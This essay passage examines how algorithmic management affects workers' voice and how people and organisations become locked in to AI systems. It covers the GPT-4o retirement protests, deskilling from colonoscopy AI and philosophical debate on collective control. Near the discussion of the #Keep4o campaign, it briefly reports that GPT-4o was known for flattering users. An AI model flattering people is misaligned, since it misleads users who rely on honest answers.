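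Dasgupta and colleagues count mutual help as voice, a broader definition than Hirschman's. A driver who warns others about a dishonest customer helps them avoid him, but doesn't try to change how the platform handles false complaints. Drivers can therefore have a busy chat group while the company hears nothing from them, though a strike may also begin in that group.

Online workers find it harder to organise. Dasgupta and colleagues describe a letter-writing campaign by people who do small tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They wanted Amazon to treat them as skilled workers and give them better ways to contact the company and the clients who set the tasks. They ran the campaign from an independent website that academic researchers had helped to design. But online workers generally compete with people they never meet, and Dasgupta and colleagues found that this discouraged them from organising.

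The review shows what workers can do, but not how many do it. Its search terms included "protest", "resistance" and "solidarity", so it was bound to find cases in which workers had spoken up. Of the 91 articles, 73 were qualitative and only four were quantitative, and just 15 focused on online work. Couriers who quit after a month without talking to anyone are much less likely to appear in such research.

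The interviews in Turkey include more people who stayed silent. Erbil and Özbilgin spoke face to face with 41 workers over four months. Some had given up on official channels and instead warned each other in private groups about police checks and customers who made false claims. One driver called WhatsApp their real app. Others pretended to follow the app's route or secretly extended their breaks. These tactics made the day easier but didn't change any rules, and because workers hid them, the company had no complaint to answer.

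These workers had unusually good reasons to keep quiet. Fewer than 14% of Turkish workers belong to a union, a union must represent 1% of the workers in its sector before it can bargain, and the government regularly suspends strikes. In 2022, couriers for the delivery company Trendyol won a 40% pay rise by protesting, but some of them lost their jobs or their access to the app. Erbil and Özbilgin argue that opaque software and an authoritarian state reinforce each other. This is plausible, but everyone they interviewed lived under both, so the interviews can't separate the two effects. They also recruited participants through other participants, which was sensible where people fear talking to strangers but may have brought in people with similar views. They stress that Turkish workers had learned to keep quiet long before delivery apps arrived.

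People in the same city can respond very differently to platforms. Researchers on an EU-funded project interviewed 229 people in seven European cities who worked through Deliveroo, Uber, Airbnb or the cleaning company Helpling. In Bologna, the cleaners mostly wanted to leave Helpling. They tried to arrange further visits directly with customers, which saved them the company's commission. The Deliveroo riders organised protests and demanded a minimum wage and guaranteed hours. The Airbnb hosts formed an association that cooperated with the company.

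All these platforms used ratings and other algorithmic tools, so the software alone can't explain the differences. A cleaner can get to know a customer and return to the same home, while a rider delivers to a different stranger each time and has little chance of working without a platform. Riders also see one another in the street, which makes organising easier. Hosts were fairly content with their income. But the groups differ in all these ways at once, and hosts often own or manage the flats they let, so it's impossible to tell from this comparison which difference mattered most. Helpling also barely operated in Bologna, where many cleaners already found work informally.

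### How Deliveroo's ranking treated a strike

Software can discourage collective voice even if nobody designed it to. The Tribunal of Bologna considered such a case in 2020, when three unions in CGIL, Italy's largest union confederation, sued Deliveroo over how riders booked their shifts.

Every Monday, riders booked shifts for the following week. Those with the best statistics could book from 11 a.m., the next group from 3 p.m. and the rest from 5 p.m., when the good shifts had often gone. The ranking depended on riders' reliability and on how often they worked at the busiest times, on weekend evenings. Reliability fell when a rider missed a booked shift or cancelled less than 24 hours before it.

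Striking during a booked shift therefore counted as missing it. Suppose a rider booked 20 shifts, worked 18 and joined a strike during the other two. On a simple count, his reliability would be 90%, the same as that of a rider who overslept twice. Both would risk having to book later the following week and getting worse shifts. The striker could protect his score by cancelling a day ahead, but that would give Deliveroo time to find a replacement and so weaken the strike.

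Deliveroo essentially argued that the system treated everyone alike because it took no account of why a rider was absent. The court ruled on 31 December 2020 that ignoring the reasons was the problem, because a rule that looks neutral can still be indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Italian law protects people who take part in union activity. The court added that Deliveroo could consider reasons when it wanted to, since it already made exceptions for certain injuries and for technical faults on the platform. It ordered the company to pay the unions €50,000 in damages and publicise the decision.

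The ruling has limits as evidence. The court did not need to identify a rider who had lost shifts by striking, because the ranking's potential to deter strikes was enough. Deliveroo had not explained exactly how the algorithm calculated the scores, so the size of the penalty is unknown. The company had stopped using the ranking in November 2020, before the ruling. But the case shows how a company can make protest riskier without threatening anyone or even noticing that a protest has taken place, since riders who joined a strike risked losing the next week's shifts as well as that night's pay.

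It also shows that workers could challenge the ranking without seeing the code. They knew enough about what lowered their scores to bring a case, and they had unions that could pay for it and a court that could order a remedy. Arda had only a message that read "low performance". The EU's Platform Work Directive now gives platform workers rights to explanations and human review of certain automated decisions.

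### Why some workers prefer the app

Several of the Turkish workers preferred platform work to their previous jobs. Fatih, who was 48, had worked long hours in a textile workshop with a supervisor standing over him, and sometimes had to wait for his pay. As a courier, he brought money home within the week. He still called the work fragile, because if his score dropped or the app gave him fewer orders, he had nobody to ask. The leader of the British network similarly said the job was great but the companies weren't.

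Such preferences make it harder to say that people like Fatih have lost their voice. He could reach his supervisor at the workshop, but the supervisor may not have listened. Erbil and Özbilgin compare platform work with the jobs their participants could realistically get, many of them informal and poorly paid, and conclude that platforms extended an existing lack of voice. Galip, a taxi driver, had more to lose. In his old job he could walk down the hall and speak to his manager, but when a passenger left her phone in his car, he spent an hour searching the app for someone to contact.

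Flexible work can also give couriers less reason to join a campaign. A student who delivers food for one term gains little from a campaign over next year's delivery fees, while a courier with a family to support may gain a lot. Both may value choosing their hours, and an agreement that fixed everyone's shifts could leave the student worse off. Some couriers who don't complain may be satisfied, and interviews with organisers are a poor way to count them.

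The evidence that workers like software for being more consistent than a supervisor is weaker. The OECD suggests that workers could benefit if managers' decisions became more consistent and objective, and American managers commonly thought the tools reduced bias. But managers in Europe and Japan were more likely to think the tools made no difference to bias or increased it, and none of these managers were describing how it feels to be managed by them. Fatih was glad to be rid of a supervisor, but that doesn't show he trusted the app to be fair. Volkan's pay rules kept changing, so he probably wouldn't have called the system consistent. Deliveroo's ranking did apply the same rule to every missed shift, but a human supervisor could have asked a rider why he wasn't there.

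## How leaving becomes costly

Fatih left a textile workshop for a delivery app, and he could presumably leave the app for something else. Being able to leave matters even for people who stay, because in Clark and colleagues' game a government can ignore anyone who would lose by leaving. A company can treat its users the same way. Lock-in is a state in which people would lose more by switching than they would gain, even if they would prefer the alternative. It can develop without anyone planning it.

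A translator who starts drafting her work with an AI system may find it hard to stop two years later. By then, her clients may use the same system and expect her to use it too. It may store her glossaries and preferred style, her office may have built its deadlines and checks around it, and she may translate less well without it than she once did. The stored glossaries make it harder to switch to another company's product. The lost skill doesn't prevent her from switching, but it makes it harder to go back to working without AI.

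### Other people's use

A product can win a market simply because it happened to get ahead. The economist Brian Arthur showed how in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and an article, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, people arrive one at a time in random order, choose whichever of two products is worth more to them at that moment, and keep it. Half of them naturally prefer product A and half prefer B.

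Suppose a user values product A at 8 and product B at 10 before anyone has adopted either, and each adopter adds 0.1 to a product's value. With *n_A* people using A and *n_B* using B, A is worth 8 + 0.1*n_A* to her and B is worth 10 + 0.1*n_B*. She therefore picks A once it leads by more than 20 users.

| Users of A | Users of B | Value of A to her | Value of B to her | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
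| 50 | 50 | 13 | 15 | B |
| 80 | 50 | 16 | 15 | A |
| 150 | 50 | 23 | 15 | A |

The users who prefer A have the opposite values, so they pick B if B leads by more than 20. Until one product has such a lead, each new user is equally likely to move the difference up or down by one. Chance eventually gives one product a lead of more than 20, after about 440 users on average with these numbers, and everyone who arrives afterwards picks that product. When A leads by 30, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 would be enough to make the user in the table pick B. When A leads by 100, the subsidy would have to exceed 8. Arthur concluded that small taxes and subsidies stop working once a market has locked in.

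Strong preferences improve a product's chances but don't guarantee that it wins. If the people who like A preferred it by 4 points instead of 2, A would win the market about two-thirds of the time.

The winner may also be the worse product in the long run. Suppose everyone values A at 10 and B at 8 at first, and each new user raises the value of the product they choose, by 0.1 for A or 0.3 for B. The first user picks A, and so does everyone after her. After 100 users A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 38 if they had chosen it instead. Arthur's best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard, which Christopher Sholes designed in the 1870s to stop the bars of his typewriter from jamming. Typists went on learning it because employers had bought it. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis later disputed the evidence that other layouts are much faster, so this lock-in may do little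 harm.

The model fits AI assistants badly in some respects. Its users choose once, but people can try a new assistant at any time and keep the old one. Nobody in the model owns the products or sets their prices, so B can't gain users through a lower price. Arthur also noted that both products can survive if the benefit of extra users levels off. For AI assistants that benefit may be small, because a person who chooses Claude does little directly to make Claude more useful to her neighbour.

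### The social media trap

Social media depends far more on who else uses it. Some of the economists who ran the experiment with parents had earlier run one with more than 1,000 American college students, described in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025). They asked students who used TikTok or Instagram how much money they would want to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. They then asked how much the students would want if all the other participants at their university had received an offer to deactivate too. Finally, they asked what students would pay, or want to be paid, for all participants, including themselves, to deactivate together. As with the parents, real money could depend on the answers.

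| Average for current users, four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| **Payment wanted for quitting alone** | $55 | $47 |
| **Payment wanted when the others also have an offer to quit** | $39 | $37 |
| **Amount they would pay for everyone to quit** | $24 | $6 |

About nine in ten users would have quit alone only if paid, yet 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid for everybody to quit. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which active users would prefer that the product did not exist but each uses it because others do. The average TikTok user is $24 worse off than if nobody on campus had the app, and would lose another $55 by giving it up alone. Being the only one without TikTok would therefore leave her roughly $79 worse off than she would be in a month when nobody had it.

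People who didn't use the platforms were even keener to be rid of them. In a policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), the same economists report that 83% of the participants who didn't use TikTok and 56% of those who didn't use Instagram would have paid something to have the platform shut down. Users who wished a platform gone most often said they stayed on it for fear of missing out. Only 5% of respondents wanted to live in a world without navigation apps, so the students didn't just dislike technology.

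The evidence suggests that a large minority or a small majority of users would prefer that the platforms not exist, but it doesn't support a more exact estimate. When the researchers asked users directly, with no money involved, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer this. TikTok's share was much lower than the payments suggest, and Instagram's was higher. A student might welcome a month without TikTok on campus and still not want it gone for good, which could explain TikTok's lower share but not Instagram's higher one.

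The sample also limits the result. All the participants were students, who probably care more than most adults about what their friends post. Bursztyn and colleagues report that only 57% of the people who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to join the deactivation study, and that women were overrepresented. Those who couldn't imagine a month without the app may well have dropped out, which would make the platforms look less popular than they are. Participants knew the shutdown would happen only if two-thirds of the university's students signed up. In the Instagram study they put the chance of that at about 45%, so most did not treat the question as purely hypothetical.

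A student who wants everybody to delete TikTok needs a collective decision, just as the parents who favoured a ban did. The company can gain users by making it more unpleasant to be left out. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of iPhones, which show messages from Android phones in green bubbles, so everyone in a conversation can see who doesn't own an iPhone.

There is little sign so far of a similar trap around any single AI assistant. Parents felt pressure to get their children some AI assistant, and a family that subscribed to a rival one would have kept up just as well.

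### Stored data and personal settings

A person's history with a product can make it hard to leave, even if nobody else uses it. *One Is Not Enough* (2026), an interview study of people who use several AI models, describes a man who stayed with Google's Gemini for his hobbies. He had already told Gemini that he was crazy about birds, and he didn't want to go through it all again with Claude.

Being able to copy the data elsewhere solves only part of the problem. In 2026 China introduced rules for AI services that simulate a human personality, and several large companies restricted or withdrew the AI companions that their users had created. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Companions Disappear*, studied 89 posts about this on the social network RedNote, with more than 3,400 comments and replies. Some users saved their conversations and tried to rebuild the companion on another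 service, but found that the records did not necessarily bring back the shared memories or the familiar way of talking. Portability rules would help users keep their records, but the companion's manner also came from the model, which belonged to the company.

Some users considered running a companion on their own computer, which would have given them more control but required equipment and expertise that many lacked. Those who moved to another company could lose the companion again if that company changed its policy. Yuan and colleagues studied what these users went through and did not try to estimate how many there were. People who had lost a companion they cared little about probably didn't post about it.

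### Work routines built around one system

Organisations can also become tied to a model because testing a replacement is expensive. Suppose an insurer has tested its instructions for sorting claims on one company's model. A rival's model would save $500 a month, but retesting the instructions would cost $10,000, so the switch would take 20 months to pay for itself. If the insurer expects to replace its model within a year anyway, it would lose money by switching now.

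OpenAI takes this kind of dependence into account. According to its help page *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, organisations whose work relies on an older model can keep using it for a limited period while they adapt. But retiring a model can also make it easier for a customer to leave. The insurer then has to test its instructions again even if it stays with the same company, so moving to the rival takes little extra work.

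Developers as a group are not tied to one company. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models, found that no single model dominated. It also warns that switching can become costly for technical and behavioural reasons. Even in a market with many models, each customer may find it hard to leave the one she has built on.

### Lost skill

Some of the most direct evidence that people lose skills to AI comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI that points out growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of these examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards.

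These doctors were experienced, so the result suggests that they lost a skill, whereas the high school students who scored lower in mathematics after using AI may never have learned the material. But the Polish study compared two periods and did not assign doctors to use AI at random. The centres also carried out more colonoscopies in the later period, and tired doctors or different patients could explain some of the fall. It is also not known how quickly the doctors would recover if they worked without AI for a few weeks. Patients may still be better off overall if the AI finds more growths than the doctors miss, but the hospital would have a problem if the system failed or if it wanted to stop using AI.

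Hila builds this kind of loss into an extension of Arthur's model. The benefit a person gets from a way of working is

*U* = *P*(*n*)/*C* + *rn*,

where *n* is the number of people who work that way, *P* is the quality of the results, *C* is the effort it takes and *r* is the gain from doing what others do. In Arthur's model a product only becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Hila assumes that quality may rise at first but falls once *n* passes some threshold, because errors spread unnoticed and people become less able to spot them.

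Suppose 100 people use AI in their work and can either check its output or skip the checks (the numbers are invented). Checking gives a quality of 10 for an effort of 2, and *r* is 0.02. If everybody checks, each person gets 10/2 + 0.02 × 100, or 7. Skipping takes an effort of only 1 and at first gives a quality of 8, so the first person to skip gets about 8. Once everyone skips, quality falls to 4 and each person gets 4/1 + 0.02 × 100, or 6. Everyone would be better off if they all went back to checking, but anyone who went back alone would get only about 5.

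Hila measures none of these quantities. He assumes, without data, that the threshold exists and that heavy delegation erodes people's ability to judge the results. The Polish study gives some support to the assumption about skill, but none to the idea that overall quality falls. Because the formula divides quality by effort, sloppy work that takes almost no time can score higher than excellent work, so it seems poorly suited to judging procedures such as colonoscopy. Hila does not regard lock-in as inevitable, because a minority who care about accuracy may keep checking and people may abandon careless delegation if the errors become bad enough.

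### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

People who feel unable to leave a service may complain instead, as ChatGPT users did in August 2025. On 7 August OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model and removed most users' access to GPT-4o, which many people had used for over a year. Thousands complained within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. Within days the company brought the model back for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026).

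Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts on X between 6 and 14 August. About 13% of the posts described relying on GPT-4o, mostly for work, and about 27% expressed an attachment to it. One user wrote that their companion, Rui, was no longer Rui without GPT-4o. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 28% discussed users' rights, compared with 15% of other posts, but they were not clearly more likely to express grief or betrayal. Just over half of the posts with words such as "forced" discussed rights, although there were only 31 such posts.

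Lai explains the protest in Hirschman's terms. Many of these users believed that their companion could exist only on OpenAI's model and that moving to another company would not save it, so they protested. Few of them wrote about moving elsewhere, which fits this explanation. But people who quietly switched to Gemini had little reason to post under #Keep4o, so the posts can't show how many left. The posts also come from an unusually committed group, with an average of almost four per account.

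OpenAI's decision to give way is harder to explain, because the company could have ignored these users if they really couldn't leave. Perhaps the protesters were less stuck than they felt, since a subscriber can cancel in a minute. Bad publicity during a major launch may also have hurt the company even if no one cancelled, and restoring a model it already had presumably cost little.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers wanted more time to adapt and liked its warmth. It also said that it had since used their feedback to improve the personality of newer models, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates the demand, because most users could not choose the model. If one user in 20 paid for ChatGPT, for example, 0.1% of all users would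 be 2% of those who could.

In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) followed the campaign until the end of March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. Posting peaked around the February retirement, above its August level, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement. Only 2.3% of the posts with enough content to classify were mainly about alternatives. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 28% said nothing else was an adequate replacement. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users built their own versions before the deadline. OpenAI still offered GPT-4o to software developers, but four days after the retirement it withdrew the version that tracked the one in ChatGPT.

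So lock-in probably helps explain why these people protested instead of leaving. They did not need the company's permission to protest, and the protest grew after OpenAI had decided. But they could keep what they had won only as long as the company allowed it, because they got the model back without any promise about how long it would stay or any say in when it would go. Similarly, the British couriers won a recruitment freeze but no control over how the app assigned orders. The model was known for flattering people, and in April 2025 OpenAI had already withdrawn an update that made this worse. The company may have been right to retire the model, but a good reason would not have given users any part in the decision.

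### Switching between AI assistants

Most people seem far less attached to a particular assistant. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed 388 people in late 2025 for *Beyond Benchmarks*. Of the 170 who gave complete answers about which assistants they used, 82% used at least two and 53% used at least three. Of the 14 people who had switched to Claude as their main assistant, 11 had come from ChatGPT, as had 18 of the 21 who had switched to Gemini. Awan and colleagues conclude that switching costs are negligible.

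That conclusion is too strong. The study recruited mainly through online forums about AI and productivity, where people enjoy trying new tools, and it used people's behaviour to infer how hard it was to switch, without measuring this directly. Using two assistants doesn't show that a person could easily give up either. Someone may try Gemini occasionally but keep three years of notes in ChatGPT. Habit may also play a part. People whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than people who had come to it from a competitor. However, those who had already left one product may have been harder to please.

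A boycott of ChatGPT in early 2026 was a larger test. OpenAI had agreed to supply AI for classified US military networks, hours after the government blacklisted its rival Anthropic for refusing the same deal. On 28 February, Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app at almost four times the usual rate, according to Sensor Tower figures in IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt*. Anthropic's Claude then overtook ChatGPT in Apple's App Store (Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, 2026).

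The historian Rutger Bregman, who promoted the boycott, put the cost of switching at "essentially zero". The forum post *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* quotes him with approval, but also discloses that its author's organisation still uses OpenAI's model in a tool that supports clinical decisions. A person can delete an app in seconds, but an organisation that replaces the model in a medical tool has to test the tool again, because a mistake could hurt a patient.

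The organisers claimed 2.5 million participants. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* compares this with ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. The participants amount to less than 0.3% of that number. Many of the other users may have had no objection to the contract or never heard of it, so they were not necessarily locked in. It would be more useful to know how many people who deleted the app had reinstalled it by the summer, but neither the one-day surge nor the organisers' total can show that.

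Lock-in to one assistant still looks weak for everyday questions. It is stronger for people with an AI companion and for organisations that have built and tested their work around one model. It could become stronger for everyone else as assistants remember more about their users and handle more of their email, files and accounts.

Easy switching gives users some leverage over each company, but only on matters where the companies differ. The boycotters could move to Claude because Anthropic had refused the contract. If every company had signed a similar contract, the boycotters could have switched just as easily, but only to another company that had signed one.

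## Whether control can be lost when nobody is forced

Nobody threatens a translator who starts using AI because her clients expect it. To show that many choices like hers can still cost a group its control, a critic of AI adoption has to defend four premises:

1. Each person or organisation adopts AI voluntarily.
2. Together, the adoptions remove the group's power to choose otherwise.
3. Nobody authorised the removal of that power.
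4. Losing the power matters in itself, even if the resulting decisions are good.

The main objections to these premises come from older disputes among philosophers and economists about wages, marriage, railways and hockey. Some of their examples apply to AI better than others.

### Choices without an acceptable alternative

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), argued that a choice can be voluntary even when every alternative is much worse. He imagines 26 women and 26 men who want to marry. The women all rank the men in the same order, and vice versa. The top-ranked woman, A, marries the top-ranked man, A′. B would have preferred A′, but he is taken, so she marries B′, and so on down to Z and Z′, who can only marry each other or stay single. Nozick says that Z and Z′ still marry voluntarily, because everybody before them acted within their rights.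 He says the same of a worker who has to take a job or starve, as long as nobody violated anyone's rights in leaving him with those options.

The philosopher Serena Olsaretti rejects this definition in *Freedom, Force and Choice* (1998). On her account, which she restates in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, a choice is not voluntary if a person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative, and an objective standard of well-being determines what is acceptable. That lack of alternatives must be her reason for choosing, so a translator who would have adopted AI anyway does so voluntarily, even if she could not have earned a living without it.

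The two accounts can disagree about the same person. Suppose 100 translators each earn $50,000 a year without AI, and each one who adopts it lowers the income of every colleague without it by $400 a year. Suppose also that nobody can live acceptably on less than $30,000. The first translators to adopt AI could have carried on without it. After 60 have adopted it, a translator without AI earns $26,000. If she adopts it only because she can't live acceptably on that, Olsaretti would say her choice is not voluntary, but Nozick would say it is, since the other 60 had every right to use AI.

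Olsaretti compares a worker who must accept any wage or suffer severe hardship with a man who hands over his money at gunpoint. In Econlib's *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, the economist Anthony de Jasay complains that this ignores the difference between the two cases and allows people to be forced without anybody forcing them. Olsaretti is asking when it is fair to hold people responsible for the costs of their choices. De Jasay's complaint would be a serious problem if she were instead trying to find someone to blame. If the translator's skills fade, telling her "you chose to use it" is a poor answer, but it doesn't follow that her colleagues did anything wrong.

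Most of the adoption described so far is voluntary even by Olsaretti's standard. A driver who ignores the navigation app arrives a little later, which is an acceptable alternative. Whether parents choose voluntarily is harder to judge, because it depends on how far a child without AI would fall behind. The clearest exception is a courier who joined a platform because nobody else would hire him. Wage data could show how many people are in his position, but not whether voluntariness should depend on how bad their alternatives are or on other people's rights. The critic does not need the premise that adoption is voluntary in such cases. If the courier did not choose voluntarily, his complaint is stronger, though it is as much about poverty as about software.

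### Cohen's locked room

The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen devised a case, examined by Schmidt (2020) in *Does collective unfreedom matter?*, in which each person is free to do something that the group cannot do together. Ten people are in a locked room with a key. Any of them can use the key to leave, but the door will let only one person out before it locks for good. Nobody leaves, so each person remains free to go, but the ten cannot all go. Cohen thought that workers under capitalism were in a similar position, because any one of them might rise out of the working class but they could not all do so. As Ehring explains in *Are Workers Forced to Work?*, capitalism can then force workers as a class to sell their labour without forcing any individual worker to do so.

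Using AI to get ahead has the same structure as Cohen's room. Any pupil might overtake her classmates with it, but they can't all overtake one another. Doing without AI is mostly the reverse. A person who leaves the room shuts the others in, whereas a family that abstains makes it slightly easier for the next family to abstain. Many parents wanted a school where no student used AI, which they could have only if all the families agreed. They are therefore better placed than Cohen's prisoners, who couldn't all leave even if they agreed to.

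Cohen's room is a closer match when the alternative to AI has limited capacity. Suppose an insurer lets software settle 10,000 claims a month and keeps enough staff to review 200 of them. Any customer may ask for a human review, but the staff could not review every claim. The philosopher John Gray objected to Cohen that telephone subscribers can't all make calls at once either, and nobody thinks this makes them unfree. His objection works in an ordinary month, when perhaps 50 customers ask for a review. It is much less convincing when the software wrongly rejects thousands of valid claims and all of those customers need the same few reviewers.

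### What a legislature could still do

A simpler reply to the second premise is that a legislature can still act, since AI adoption doesn't repeal any laws. China restricted AI companions after people had grown attached to them, and ICML barred language models from part of its reviewing when many researchers already wanted to use them. Groups seldom lose all power to choose otherwise, so the premise is too strong as stated. Widespread adoption more plausibly makes that power harder to use.

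How hard it is for a group to act together depends partly on what sort of agreement it needs. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), distinguished two situations in which everybody would be better off if they all chose differently. In one, people don't switch only because each expects the others not to. If enough of them switch together, nobody wants to switch back. Some parents said they would keep AI from their child if no classmates used it, and for them a meeting at school might be enough. In the other situation, each person gains by breaking the agreement, so somebody has to enforce it.

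Schelling also asked how many people have to cooperate before they benefit from it, even if nobody else does. In the parents' invented payoffs, a family that used AI got 1 if no other family used it and −2 if all the others did, while a family that abstained got 0 in the first case and −4 in the second. Suppose a class has 21 such families, and the payoffs change steadily with the share of other families using AI.

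| Families that agree to abstain | Payoff to each of them | Payoff to one that breaks the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 12 | −1.8 | −0.35 |
| 16 | −1 | 0.25 |
| 21 | 0 | 1 |

When every family uses AI, each gets −2. If 11 families agree not to use it, they are no better off, but if 12 agree, they are slightly better off, even though the other nine still use AI. So the parents don't need a law, or even everybody's consent, to recover some of what they have lost. But each of the 12 would do better by cheating, and the temptation doesn't go away as more families join.

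Schelling noted that enforcement usually depends on whether anyone can observe individual choices. A referee can see who is wearing a helmet, but a school can't see which pupils ask a chatbot for help at home. A legislature would have the same difficulty.

Legislatures may also act late or not at all, which Living Economics' *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* attributes to special interests and a lack of foresight. Delay matters if people lose the skills they would need to do without AI. Suppose a country wants its hospitals to be able to perform colonoscopies without AI. It has lost very little control if its doctors could regain their old skill in a month, but a lot if it would have to train a new generation of doctors, even though the legislature has the same legal powers in both cases. The dispute over the second premise is therefore mainly about facts, and researchers could settle much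 of it by measuring how long such reversals take and what they cost.

### Results that nobody approved

Few people would dispute that the third premise describes what happened. Leonia's residents did not authorise the traffic on their streets, and programmers never voted to let Stack Overflow decline. Nozick would ask why anybody needed to authorise these outcomes.

Nozick offers several counterexamples to the view that people have a right to a say in decisions that importantly affect their lives. If four men propose to a woman, her answer will affect all of them, but nobody thinks that the five should vote on it. The musicians in Arturo Toscanini's orchestra depended on him for their income, but they had no right to a say in when he retired. Nozick allows that people who make such decisions should perhaps consider the effects on others, but he holds that others have no right to take part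 if the decision is not theirs to make.

In another of Nozick's examples, a man lends his bus to a group of people for a year while he is abroad. They arrange their lives around it, and when he returns they demand a say in what happens to it. Nozick thinks their claim has no merit, since the bus belongs to the owner and they came to rely on it only because it made their lives better. OpenAI could have made much the same argument to the people who campaigned to keep GPT-4o.

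But suppose the borrowers used the bus so much that their local railway closed. Once the owner takes the bus back, the borrowers are worse off than before he lent it. Nozick could answer that the railway company had a right to close the line. That may show nobody wronged them, but they could still reasonably wish someone had asked them about the railway first.

The economist Alfred Kahn described a real railway that closed in this way. According to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), trains were slow and uncomfortable but were the only reliable way to reach Ithaca, New York, in all weathers. Most of the time people preferred to drive, fly or take a bus. The remaining passengers didn't bring in enough money, so the railway ended the service in May 1959, to commuters' dismay. Kahn called this the "tyranny of small decisions". Each traveller had decided only how to make the next journey,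 and nobody had asked them whether to keep the line.

Suppose the line lost $60,000 a year, and 10,000 residents would each have paid $10 a year to know that they could get home in a snowstorm. Together they would have paid $100,000, so the line was worth keeping. But they paid only when they travelled, and the railway never received that money. If each resident would have paid only $5, the total would have been $50,000, and the company was right to close the line, however dismayed people were. Residents could express dismay without paying anything, so their dismay doesn't show whether the line was worth keeping.

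Kahn's argument applies to AI where an alternative needs regular use to survive. Someone who asks a chatbot about an error message is only deciding how to fix a program, and she may still want a public forum to exist for questions the chatbot can't answer. The argument applies less well where the alternative takes almost nothing to keep, as with pens and paper, which remain available when people use AI to draft letters.

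Kahn and Nozick disagree less than they seem to. Kahn's claim is partly factual, because it depends on what people would have chosen if asked. Researchers can investigate that, as Bursztyn and colleagues did when they asked students what they would pay for everybody to leave TikTok. Nozick's argument doesn't depend on the answer, because he would see no injustice in the closure even if every traveller in Ithaca would have voted to keep the trains. Their remaining disagreement is about values, namely whether a group has any claim to decide together what its members and suppliers have a right to decide separately.

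### Unchecked power and individual options

The fourth premise is hardest to defend when AI decides well. Google sped up traffic in ten cities without consulting the drivers, and one could fairly ask what they lost.

People who voluntarily adopt AI decisions lose very little if freedom belongs only to individuals and consists of the options open to them. Schmidt defends the claim that freedom belongs only to individuals. He argues that freedom is valuable because it lets individual people live by their own ideas of a good life. He also cites the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's warning that rulers can limit people's actual freedom in the name of some higher freedom of the group. Anyone who counts the freedom of groups also has to say which groups. A woman belongs to a town, a profession and perhaps a church, but also to the group of people who share her surname, and it is hard to find a principle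 that includes the first three and leaves out the last.

The philosopher Philip Pettit agrees that options matter but thinks that power matters too. In his view, a person is unfree to the extent that somebody else has the power to interfere in her choices and she does not control that power. A slave whose kind master lets her do as she likes is still unfree, because he could interfere if he changed his mind. Pettit's view is called republican, after a tradition in political philosophy.

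Schmidt uses it to explain Cohen's room without treating the ten prisoners as a group with a freedom of its own. Each prisoner is unfree because any of the others could lock her in for life by walking out. She could prevent this by leaving first, but that would lock the others in, so her control is poor. Telephone subscribers have no comparable power over one another, since they could block somebody's call only by all calling at the same time, and they rarely act together.

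Pettit's view supports the fourth premise in cases where AI adoption gives someone unchecked power. Schmidt points out that people can control another's power by preventing interference, stopping it once it has begun or imposing consequences afterwards. GPT-4o's users could not prevent OpenAI from withdrawing the model. Their protest in August 2025 reversed the decision, but the same tactic failed six months later. They could still punish the company by cancelling their subscriptions, which gave them a little control. How unfree they were also depends on what was at stake. Losing a favourite chatbot matters less than losing access to work, so the same kind of power over couriers is more worrying.

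The view gives less support in the case of Leonia. The drivers did not act together, so they had no more power over the town than telephone subscribers have over one another. The town can check a navigation company's power to send cars down a street by closing the street. Chin and colleagues observed that a group may also lose control without anybody gaining it. If nobody holds the power that a town has lost, Pettit's definition gives no reason to call its residents less free.

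A critic who still objects has to claim that self-government is worth something to people beyond its effect on their options and on who has power over them. Many people believe this, and would want to elect their own council even if a well-meaning stranger could run the town better. Evidence can show whether a company has gained power or traffic has improved, but not how much self-government is worth to people who would get good decisions without it.

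### Hockey helmets and people who disagree

When a group gains control over a matter, members who disagree have to live with the result. Schelling took his best-known example from a 1969 *Newsweek* report, published after the hockey player Teddy Green suffered a brain injury from a stick. Most players still went without helmets. Some believed that a helmet would make them play worse, and others feared ridicule. One player admitted that it was foolish not to wear one, but he didn't because the others didn't. He said that if the league required helmets, they would all wear them and nobody would mind. Another player, Don Awrey, announced that he would start wearing one whatever anybody said, but according to Schelling, he did not.

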